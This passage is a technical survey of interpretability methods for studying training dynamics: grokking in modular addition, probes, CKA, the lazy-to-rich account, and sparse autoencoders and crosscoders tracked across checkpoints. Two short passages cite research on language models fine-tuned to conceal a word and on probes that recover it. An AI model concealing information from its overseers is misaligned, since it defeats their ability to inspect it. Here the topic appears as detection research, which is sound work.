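| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The loss and accuracy curves barely change for 8,000 epochs while the network switches from one way of answering the training sums to another. The total of the squared weights falls smoothly over the same period, which suggests that weight decay drives circuit formation as well as cleanup. During cleanup, this total drops sharply, and the embedding table and output weights become concentrated on a few frequencies.

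Accuracy on unseen sums doesn't rise until cleanup because the memorising parts of the network still raise the score of some arbitrary wrong answer. In an invented example, the circuit scores the right answer 5 points above every rival, and the memorising parts add 5.1 points to one wrong answer. The network gives the wrong answer, but a small change in either number is enough to reverse the result. Nanda and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. During training, accuracy computed from the key frequencies alone was higher than the whole network's accuracy, so the network could generalise before it had removed the interference.

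The phase boundaries are approximate because they are placed at bends in smooth curves. Restricted loss keeps falling after epoch 9,400, so the circuit is still improving when accuracy jumps. Circuit formation therefore overlaps with the jump, although most of the circuit forms before it.

Four more runs with other random seeds went through the same phases. All of them had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. The runs used three or four key frequencies instead of five, and mostly different ones.

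The delay before the network generalises depends on how much training data it has. When trained on 60 per cent or more of the sums, it generalised at once, with no gap between training and test loss. With 10 or 20 per cent, it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay, the network did not grok and excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit apparently never began to form. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

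### Why one circuit replaces another

By epoch 1,400 the network already answers every training sum correctly, so it is not obvious why further training should change how it computes those answers. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces larger scores from smaller weights.

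Their argument starts from two opposing pressures. The training loss can always fall a little further if the right answer's lead over the other answers grows, and the easiest way to increase that lead is to make the weights larger. Weight decay pushes the weights towards zero by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. Suppose a memorising circuit needs weights with a total length (the square root of that sum) of 30 to give right answers a lead of 10, and a generalising circuit needs only 20. For the same training loss, their penalties are then in the ratio 900 to 400. Training can lower the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

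Varma and colleagues say this produces grokking only if the network has both a generalising circuit and a memorising one, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly. They checked the logic in a simulation that replaced the two circuits with fixed tables of answers, each with an adjustable strength. When all three conditions held, test loss fell late. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables strengthened at the same speed, it fell immediately. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to cause a delay, but not that real networks meet them.

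The experiments on real networks rely on how each circuit's efficiency depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer to new examples and does not have to change. There should therefore be a critical number of examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Training with weight decay should favour generalisation above that number and memorisation below it.

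To test the idea, Varma and colleagues measured each circuit separately. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data that waves like those in the rotation algorithm accounted for over 95 per cent of the size of the output scores. As predicted, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores when trained on more examples, and the generalising networks did not.

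The theory also predicted that a grokked network would lose its ability to generalise if training continued on a small enough subset of the same data, because memorisation would again become the more efficient option. Nobody had reported this effect before Varma and colleagues, who call it ungrokking. They trained networks on every sum modulo 113 and then continued with subsets of different sizes. Below a certain size, test accuracy dropped from near perfect to near zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. If the theory is right, the strength of weight decay should not affect the subset size at which accuracy drops, because weight decay penalises both circuits alike. The curves for different strengths almost coincided. Ungrokking also appeared on many of nine other tasks. These results strongly support the theory, because ordinary forgetting usually involves learning something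 new, and these networks saw only examples they had already learned.

Near the critical size, the circuits might end up equally strong, and test accuracy would then rise late and only part of the way. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking and looked for it in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training sums. At least six runs ended that way, one with a test accuracy of 83 per cent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is, because the theory would also have been consistent with one circuit dominating in every run.

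The critical size depended on a network's history. A network trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent test accuracy with some 2,000 examples, but networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification, and that their account does not fully explain grokking without weight decay, which Power and colleagues' original networks could do. They suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does.

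Efficiency also doesn't explain the length of the delay. In one run, the generalising circuit's contribution to the right answer's score overtook the memorising circuit's by epoch 1,500, but test loss only began to fall at epoch 3,500, and the network generalised well by epoch 6,000. The method tends to overstate the generalising circuit's contribution, so the real crossover was probably later, but the order of events agrees with Nanda and colleagues' phases. It is still an open question why the generalising circuit develops slowly. Nanda and colleagues speculate that each part of a circuit is little use until the others exist, so the gradients are small at first and grow as the parts improve together.

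### What the measures depend on

Calculating restricted and excluded loss requires knowing the key frequencies, which differ from run to run. Nanda and colleagues found them by examining the trained network, so anyone watching a new run would not yet know which frequencies to use. As a partial solution, they suggest deleting each of the 56 distinct frequencies in turn and taking the largest resulting loss. This still requires knowing in advance that the network will solve the task with waves.

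Finding the algorithm also took a lot of manual work on a small network that does a single task with a single circuit. A language model has many circuits that develop at different speeds, and for most of its abilities nobody has a formula comparable to the five cosines. The measures move before the jump, but Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when it would happen. For example, they knew of no value of restricted loss at which test accuracy has to rise.

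Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Beyond Progress Measures*. They argue that existing measures describe properties of networks that have reached small weights, without proof that those properties are necessary for getting there. They propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and report that it follows the test loss almost exactly once training accuracy is perfect. Their demand for an explanation of why a measure works is reasonable, but their own measure has two problems. Shrinking the whole embedding table would lower the average distance even if the numbers had no useful arrangement. And because the measure moves together with test loss, it reveals less about the plateau than one that moves earlier.

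Gu and colleagues argue that a network can answer an unseen sum only if the training set contains suitable sums nearby, so the choice of training examples limits the maximum test accuracy. A random sample usually covers the addition table well enough that this limit has no visible effect. With a deliberately uneven sample, a network could form its circuit and still fail on part of the test set.

### Do other networks learn the same circuit?

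In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the rotation algorithm. But those networks were fairly similar to one another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a wider range of networks on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm, which they call the pizza. They call the rotation algorithm the clock.

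The pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. For 9 + 7 on the ordinary clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 240 degrees. Doubling that gives 480 degrees, which is the same as 120, or four o'clock again. For 9 + 3, though, the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The formulas for the scores show the same weakness:

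clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. Using several circles compensates for this, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 33 per cent accuracy and three gave 91 per cent.

The algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. The pizza algorithm finds midpoints, which does not require multiplication, so it suits networks that rely less on attention. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously, from equal weight on every token to the attention of a normal transformer. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, while those with strong attention mostly learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them.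 Some networks seemed to use both.

Restricted loss cannot distinguish a pizza network from a clock network. It is computed from only the part of the scores that varies with a + b, so the pizza network's extra factor, which depends on a − b, is replaced by its average of about 0.64. This leaves a weaker copy of a clock network's scores. A falling restricted loss is good evidence that a wave-based circuit is forming, but identifying which one requires another test, such as checking whether the correct answer's score depends on a − b.

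Many networks fit neither picture neatly. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100 per cent accuracy, only 34 per cent had embeddings that Zhong and colleagues classed as circular. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Their criterion is strict, though, because it requires each of the main directions of the embedding table to be an almost pure wave. A direction that mixes two frequencies fails, even though a network could still use it to compute an answer by rotation.

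McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only 14 belongs to both groups. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a neuron tuned to one frequency still responds to a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Neurons at other frequencies respond to other groups, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all the groups.

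McCracken and colleagues prove that, on this account, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. With 113 possible answers, their formula shows that six randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a 90 per cent chance that the right answer leads every other by at least 0.6. Nanda and colleagues found three to five frequencies, which is in the same range. McCracken and colleagues' own clock, pizza and simpler networks followed the logarithmic trend closely across moduli of very different sizes, both prime and composite. The exception is a one-layer network without an embedding table, which learns every available frequency.

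McCracken and colleagues hope that the procedure extends beyond addition, but the evidence for this is less settled. Earlier researchers claimed that networks combine permutations, or reorderings of a list, using a generalised form of the rotation algorithm. A later analysis of networks trained under the same conditions instead found circuits that sort the permutations into groups. McCracken and colleagues note that they would expect this grouping from their account, but they offer the idea of a single algorithm for all tasks of this kind as a conjecture to test.

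## What can probes and similarity scores show across training?

Probes need only a set of inputs labelled with some property, such as each word's part of speech. Unlike restricted and excluded loss, they do not require researchers to know which algorithm the network will learn. Similarity scores do not even need labels, because they compare the activations of two checkpoints directly. Researchers can use both methods on almost any network, but the results are easy to misinterpret.

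### Fitting a probe

A linear probe takes the activations h that a network produces for an input and computes a score for each possible label from the weighted sum Wh + b. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher leaves the network's own weights alone and chooses W and b to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

over n labelled inputs. The first term is small when the probe gives the right labels a high probability. The second penalises large probe weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on inputs held back from the fitting then shows how well a weighted sum can recover the property. There is a good reason to keep probes this simple. Given the activations for 60 and 50, a large enough probe could learn modular addition by itself, and its success would reveal nothing about the network.

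With many checkpoints, a researcher can fit a new probe at each one or apply a single probe to all of them. Refitting tests whether the information is present at each checkpoint, while a fixed probe tests whether the network still encodes it in the same way. A fixed probe can therefore fail even when the information is still there, as in the rotation example. Applying a probe fitted to the final checkpoint to earlier ones can also show when the final encoding appeared, which may be long after the information first became readable.

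Some researchers instead fit one probe to activations pooled from several checkpoints. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) did this with language models fine-tuned to conceal a word, and the probe identified the word with over 98 per cent accuracy in every layer. But the fitting and test sets contained activations from the same checkpoints, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise checkpoints, as the paper acknowledges. To show that several checkpoints share an encoding, researchers have to test the probe on checkpoints that were left out of the fitting entirely.

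### What the probe learns by itself

Most words have the same part of speech nearly every time they occur. A probe that can identify the word can therefore memorise its usual part of speech, even if the network represents nothing about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

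On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on parts of speech but 92.8 per cent on random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

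Comparisons between checkpoints run into the same problem, as this invented example shows:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Control accuracy | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Selectivity | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The rise in the first row could mean that the network learned the property between the two checkpoints. But control accuracy rose even more, so individual words may simply have become easier for the probe to recognise. The smaller gap between the two accuracies doesn't show that the property became harder to read, because there is less room for a gap as both approach 1. The probe's error rate on the real task was 80 per cent of its control error rate at the early checkpoint (0.28 against 0.35) and 75 per cent at the late one (0.09 against 0.12), a slight improvement. We can't tell from these numbers whether the network learned anything about the property,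 and reporting only the selectivity would hide that uncertainty.

Hewitt and Liang's method assumes that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe prompts the language model itself, and it scored 74 per cent on a control task with random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A network's activations can also help with the control task by making words easy to identify. When control accuracy changes between checkpoints, some of the change therefore comes from the network.

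Description-length probing measures how much data the probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose that two people both have the activations for 1,000 words, and one of them has to send the other the part of speech of each word, out of four equally common ones. Without a probe, each label costs 2 bits. With a probe, a label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the right answer. The sender transmits the first labels at full price, both people fit the same probe to them, and they refit it as more labels arrive. At one checkpoint the costs might be:

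| Labels sent | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Next 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Next 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Last 600 | 0.2 | 120 |

The total is 520 bits. If the probe at a later checkpoint reached 0.2 bits after only 100 labels, the total would be 200 + 900 × 0.2 = 380 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the property is easier to extract at the later checkpoint. Random tags take many bits to send because the probe has to learn them word by word.

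A further check is to probe the same architecture with random weights. An untrained network still passes on information about its input, so probes can read some properties before any learning. In the single-author preprint *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) fitted probes to OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. Each probe had to distinguish a Python construct, such as the "for" that begins a loop, from the same word in a string, a comment or another role. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Median accuracy over 164 constructs was 65.3 per cent in the untrained network and 99.8 per cent at the first trained checkpoint, after 1,000 steps and about 4 billion tokens. Accuracy had almost no room to rise over the next 2 trillion tokens, so it could not show when any later change happened.

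### Probes in language-model pretraining

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a model that learns to fill in missing words, and tested about 62 checkpoints over a million training steps. Linear probes for linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and the names of people or places, made 97 per cent of their total improvement within the first 20 per cent of training. Most tests of factual and common-sense knowledge took more than half of training to reach that point. The model improved little on many of the reasoning tests, and on one of them it did best before training began.

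Only the first of these results comes from fitted probes. Liu and colleagues tested facts by having the model complete sentences such as "You can use [blank] to bathe your dog", which measures what it can produce. The difference in speed seems unlikely to come from the type of test, because the model also learned quickly on many tests that used no fitted probe and instead compared its scores for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

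Later studies put this early learning within about the first thousand steps of Pythia's training, as van der Wal and colleagues found. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for signs of learning that appear before a probe improves. They studied 12 properties, ranging from word frequency to types of named entity, at 19 checkpoints of the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. At every layer and checkpoint they fitted new probes, three for the real task and three for a control.

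They then measured how sensitive the model's loss is to the directions that each probe reads. For each prediction, they computed the gradient g, which gives the change in the next-token loss for a small change in each activation. If the columns of U are the probe's k directions in a d-dimensional activation space, the share of the gradient that lies along them is

π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖².

Random directions would capture k/d on average, so Wang and colleagues take log₂ of the ratio of π to k/d. They subtract the same quantity for the control probe and call the result Concept Energy. Suppose a probe reads 10 directions out of 1,000, so random ones would capture 1 per cent on average. If the real probe's directions capture 4 per cent and the control's capture 2 per cent, Concept Energy is 2 − 1 = 1, which means the loss is twice as sensitive to the real probe's directions as to the control's.

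The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger. In the larger model, most of the peaks for grammatical and semantic categories fell between steps 64 and 1,000. Some properties had several peaks, even though their probes improved steadily.

This is suggestive evidence that the loss becomes sensitive to a property before the property is easy to read. But the comparison is uneven, because Wang and colleagues date one curve by its first peak and the other by its steepest rise, and a curve with several peaks is more likely to have an early one. They filter out spurious peaks and count two events as simultaneous if their dates differ by less than a factor of about 1.4. But with checkpoints roughly a factor of two apart, a single noisy value could shift a date substantially.

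### Comparing whole representations

A probe can find only the property it was built for. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares two complete representations by checking whether they treat the same inputs as similar. Let X be a table of activations at one checkpoint, with one row per input, and X′ the table for the same n inputs at another. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = X′X′ᵀ contain the inner product of every pair of rows, which is large when two inputs have large activations in similar directions. The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts averages. Then

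HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)).

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, works here like a covariance between the two sets of similarities. CKA rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. Rotating all the activations leaves every inner product unchanged, so CKA avoids the correspondence problem without an alignment step.

It has a different weakness, which the earlier two-activation example can show. The inputs are the four possible combinations of the two properties, *y* and *z*:

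| Activations at first checkpoint | Activations at second checkpoint | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| (*y*, *z*) | the same, rotated by any angle | 1.00 |
| (*y*, *z*) | (*y*, 3*z*) | 0.78 |
| (*y*, 3*z*) | (0, 3*z*) | 0.99 |

In the second row, a probe could still read both properties perfectly, but the score drops because one of them has grown. In the third, the network has lost *y* completely, but the score barely changes because *z* accounts for nearly all the variation. CKA mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary most, and a new ability may depend on directions along which they vary less.

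Researchers often compute the similarity score for every pair of checkpoints and plot the results as a heatmap, with training time along both axes. A bright square on the diagonal marks a period in which the representation hardly changed, and a sharp edge between two squares marks a period of rapid change. Steady drift produces a bright band along the diagonal that fades with distance from it. A bright patch away from the diagonal can reveal a return to an earlier arrangement, which comparing only neighbouring checkpoints would miss.

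A heatmap does not show what changed, and its appearance depends on checkpoint spacing and the choice of inputs. Pythia's checkpoints come at each doubling of the step count at first, then every thousand steps, so a steady drift could look like an abrupt change in pace where the schedule switches. If only 1 per cent of the inputs require the new ability, even a complete change in how the network represents them may leave no visible edge in the heatmap.

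### The lazy-to-rich account of grokking

Probes and CKA describe the representation, but a network's answers also depend on its readout, the final layer that turns the representation into scores. This distinction is central to a disagreement about what a network does before it groks.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the network at first barely changes its features. In what theorists call lazy training, the weights w stay close enough to their starting values w₀ that the output follows a straight-line approximation:

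f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) depends only on the input and the random starting weights, so it acts as a fixed set of features, and training finds the best way to combine them. In rich training, the features change too. On this account, grokking happens when a network first fits its training examples using its initial features, which suit the task poorly, and only later learns better ones.

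Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this on a task where the right answer is half the square of the input's position along one hidden direction. If the input has D dimensions, a model with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that learns features can learn the task from about D. With a training set between those sizes, a lazy network can fit the training examples but generalises only once its weights have turned towards the hidden direction.

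Kumar and colleagues controlled how lazy the training was by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a lot, so the network can fit its examples without altering its features. Raising α lengthened the grokking delay, and lowering it removed the delay. The same adjustment worked on handwritten digits and on the modular addition transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay. It grokked while its weights grew larger overall, which is hard to explain if grokking depends on weight decay favouring a more efficient circuit.

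Theoretical work has since supported this order of events. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast first phase that leads to the lazy solution and a slow second phase that leads to the rich one. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models first, treats grokking as the result of a badly chosen starting point that leaves a network in the lazy regime.

### Does the representation improve before onset?

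If the features stayed fixed until onset, a measure of representation quality should be flat until then. To test this, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (*Two Speeds of Learning*, 2026) split the network into an encoder φ, which is everything up to the last layer, and a readout W, so that f(x) = Wφ(x). They trained an ordinary feedforward network and a transformer on each of three tasks: addition modulo 113, combining reorderings of five items, and the hidden-product task that Barak and colleagues used, with 3 relevant positions out of 40.

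Their main measure, the critical dimension, is computed from the encoder's activations alone:

1. Group the activations by the right answer and pick two groups.
2. Project both groups onto N random directions and check whether a flat boundary can still separate them.
3. Repeat with other groups and directions to estimate p(N), the probability that separation succeeds.
4. Add up 1 − p(N) over all values of N.

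If separation always failed with 20 directions and always succeeded with 21, the critical dimension would be 20. A low critical dimension means the groups are so well separated that a few random directions preserve the difference. Linear probe accuracy is less sensitive, because fitting finds the best available direction. Two groups can spread out so much along other directions that most random projections mix them, while the best direction still separates them perfectly.

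Chou and colleagues defined onset as the point where test accuracy first passed 5 per cent of its eventual maximum, or 60 per cent on the third task, where guessing gives 50 per cent. In all six combinations of task and architecture, the critical dimension began to fall before onset. The share of the total fall that came before onset ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent for training examples and from about 5 to 50 per cent for test examples.

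The early threshold makes this result more convincing, since the fall before onset cannot be part of the main rise in accuracy. Only the figures for test examples matter here, because a network that is only memorising may also pull its training examples apart. At 50 per cent, they are clearly inconsistent with a frozen representation, but at 5 per cent the lazy-to-rich account is nearly right. The count also starts at the beginning of training, so it includes improvement from when the network was still fitting its training examples. The transformer on the third task clearly grokked with only one of three random seeds.

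Chou and colleagues also argue that the readout favours the training examples before onset. Their evidence is a CKA score between the encoder's activations and a matrix recording which inputs share a correct answer. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, a higher score means a new readout trained on those activations would start to improve faster. The score was higher for training examples than for test examples. This gap was typically largest after the network reached full training accuracy and before onset, then shrank. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok.

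But the formula for this score does not include the readout weights W. The gap shows that the encoder had organised the training examples by answer better than the unseen ones, so the bias was at least partly in the representation. A better way to isolate the readout is to fit a new linear probe to the same activations and compare its accuracy with the network's.

Chou and colleagues use that comparison to re-examine a known case of grokking on handwritten digits, which requires unusually large starting weights and only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Before onset, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, so the network's readout had overfitted. The probe's own accuracy was falling and the critical dimension was rising, so training was also making the representation worse. With normal starting weights and 10,000 images, both the delay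 and the warning signs disappeared. Kumar and colleagues had used the large-weight set-up as their digits example, so these results support their claim that laziness controls the delay, but the set-up is a poor model of how useful features form.

The two accounts overlap. In five of the six combinations, Chou and colleagues' comparison runs used a smaller output scale, the adjustment Kumar and colleagues introduced, usually together with more training data. The straight-line approximation is also exact only as α approaches infinity, so any real network learns some features from the start. The evidence supports slow feature learning before onset, at a rate that varies widely between tasks and architectures.

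### Information that the network does not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available. In the two-activation example, if the later layers use *z* but not *y*, a probe can still recover *y* perfectly, although *y* has no effect on the output. The models fine-tuned to conceal a word are a less artificial case. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that the word can be present in the activations even when the model's output vocabulary does not directly reveal it.

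Ablation can test whether the network uses the information. Elazar and colleagues removed it, as Wang and colleagues describe, by finding the direction that a linear probe reads and deleting it from the activations. For a direction w, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (w · h) w / ‖w‖².

Deleting the direction w = (1, 0) from h = (*y*, *z*) leaves (0, *z*), which doesn't change the behavior of a network that ignores *y*. Any deletion may do some damage, so a fair comparison also deletes the same number of random directions. If performance drops more than it does with random deletions, the network was using something along w, though this may be a related property that shares the direction. If performance doesn't change, the network may still carry a second copy of the property in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

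Repeating the test at each checkpoint can distinguish when information becomes readable from when the network starts to depend on it. Wilam ran a similar test on OpenCoder, but he set neurons to zero instead of deleting a probe's directions. He silenced the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most strongly to a construct and subtracted the damage done by silencing random sets of the same size. For 16 constructs whose grammar fixes what comes next, the median extra loss was 0.06 after 4 billion tokens, 0.25 after 84 billion and 0.40 after 2 trillion. Median probe accuracy was at least 99.8 per cent at all three points. The last two estimates are too uncertain to show that the loss rose between them, but the rise from the first checkpoint to the last is clearer. The model apparently came to rely much more on these neurons long after a probe could read the constructs almost perfectly.

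## How can one follow a single feature from checkpoint to checkpoint?

Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, so researchers can list thousands of features at one checkpoint and look for each of them at another. Probes find only properties that researchers have thought to label, and CKA can show that a representation changed but not which part. Because training moves feature directions even when the features persist, researchers using sparse autoencoders also need a way to match features between checkpoints.

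### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds the active features together to rebuild the activations. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, use a standard version. For activations h, it computes

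fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + b′.

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Feature i is therefore active only when h extends far enough along the encoder direction eᵢ to make the sum with the bias bᵢ positive. The decoder direction dᵢ has length 1, and an active feature adds fᵢ times this direction to the reconstruction ĥ. The offset b′ is the same for every input. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average, over many tokens of text, of

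‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the total feature activity multiplied by λ.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, at a penalty of 2.8λ. They also equal twice the third direction, at a penalty of only 2λ, so the penalty favours the explanation with one active feature. Real dictionaries work the same way but have thousands of directions, far more than the layer has activations. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, which is partly subjective.

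### Separate dictionaries and fixed dictionaries

The most obvious way to follow features is to train a new dictionary at each checkpoint and then match features between checkpoints. Features can be matched by the similarity of their decoder directions, but this fails when the directions move a lot. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most features' directions in a Pythia model before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their directions afterwards.

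Matching features that are active on the same tokens avoids this problem, but it can fail when the later dictionary splits a feature in two. Suppose one early feature is active on all verbs, while the later dictionary has one feature for past-tense verbs and another, equally common, for all other verbs. If verbs are a small share of the text, the early feature's on-off pattern has a correlation of about 0.71 with each later one. A researcher who requires 0.8 for a match would report that one feature had disappeared and two had appeared, although the network may represent verbs exactly as before. Dictionaries trained with different random seeds also learn partly different features (Paulo and Belrose, cited in He, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Read Out*), so some mismatches would appear even between two dictionaries for the same checkpoint.

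Applying the final checkpoint's dictionary to earlier checkpoints avoids the need to match features between dictionaries. But like a fixed probe, this method measures every feature along its final direction, so a feature that rotates steadily into place can seem to form suddenly. It also cannot show that an earlier feature disappeared, because the dictionary contains only features of the final network.

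### Starting each dictionary from the last

Xu and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, trains the first checkpoint's dictionary from random weights and starts each later dictionary from the previous one. Feature 4,000 in one dictionary therefore starts out as feature 4,000 in the next, and a short period of training adapts it to the new activations. In an example with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the first dictionary used 300 million tokens and later ones used 5 or 15 million. The total for the example's 57 checkpoints is 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every dictionary used 300 million. Researchers can also run the method while the network is still training, because each dictionary depends only on earlier ones.

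Xu and colleagues justify the method by bounding how far one training step can move the activations. If the gradient's length is at most G, and a change in the weights changes the activations by at most L times as much, then a step with learning rate η moves the activations by at most about ηLG. But most neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes the bound between them 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that no real series of checkpoints is perfectly continuous.

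A feature can keep its number in the dictionary while its meaning changes. Xu and colleagues followed one feature that was first active on the word "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm" and "law firm". By the end of training, the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies. Other features moved to a different word or expanded from one word to a broader concept. Some of these shifts may reflect changes in the network, but others may come from the dictionary switching between several good ways to divide up the same activations.

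Xu and colleagues checked whether tracking forwards had shaped their results by starting from the final dictionary and working backwards. Features formed and settled into their final directions in much the same overall pattern as in the forward run. This makes it less likely that early features had used up the dictionary's capacity, but it does not show that any numbered feature has the same history in both directions.

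Xu and colleagues also use a progress measure that follows a feature by its examples instead of its number. They take the tokens that activate the feature most strongly at the final checkpoint, typically 25, and run the same text through earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the measure is the average similarity among those tokens' activations minus the average among random tokens' activations. It cannot trace features that disappear before the final checkpoint, and it can fail when the whole representation changes. In one small GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed the same way early in training, so random tokens had a similarity close to 1 and the measure was close to zero for every feature.

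Stage-wise model diffing also uses continued training, here to study fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but researchers usually also change the text they use to study the model, so a feature may seem new only because the original model was never tested on suitable text. To separate the effects of new weights and new text, Bricken and colleagues (2024) start with a dictionary trained on the original model and its usual data. They then continue training it in stages, using the original model with the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model with the original data, and finally the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data.

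A feature that appears only in the last stage probably came from fine-tuning. If it appears when the original model processes the fine-tuning data, the original model could already represent it. The comparison is less useful within ordinary pretraining, where successive checkpoints are usually trained on the same kind of text, but it could help when developers change the data mix partway through.

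### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one shared list of features for several checkpoints, layers or models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Ge and colleagues adapted it to pretraining, as did Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*. The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint and trains the crosscoder on all the resulting activations together. If h(c) is the activations that checkpoint c produces for a token, the crosscoder computes

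f = ReLU(Σ_c E(c) h(c) + b)

ĥ(c) = D(c) f + b(c)

and training minimises

Σ_c ‖h(c) − ĥ(c)‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ(c)‖.

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E(c), and the crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs together before applying ReLU, which gives one list f of feature activations for the token that all checkpoints share. Each checkpoint also has its own offset b(c) and decoder matrix D(c), whose column dᵢ(c) is the direction of feature i at that checkpoint. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors across checkpoints. The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its decoder column, known as its decoder norm. Without that factor, the crosscoder could avoid the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and lengthening every column to compensate.

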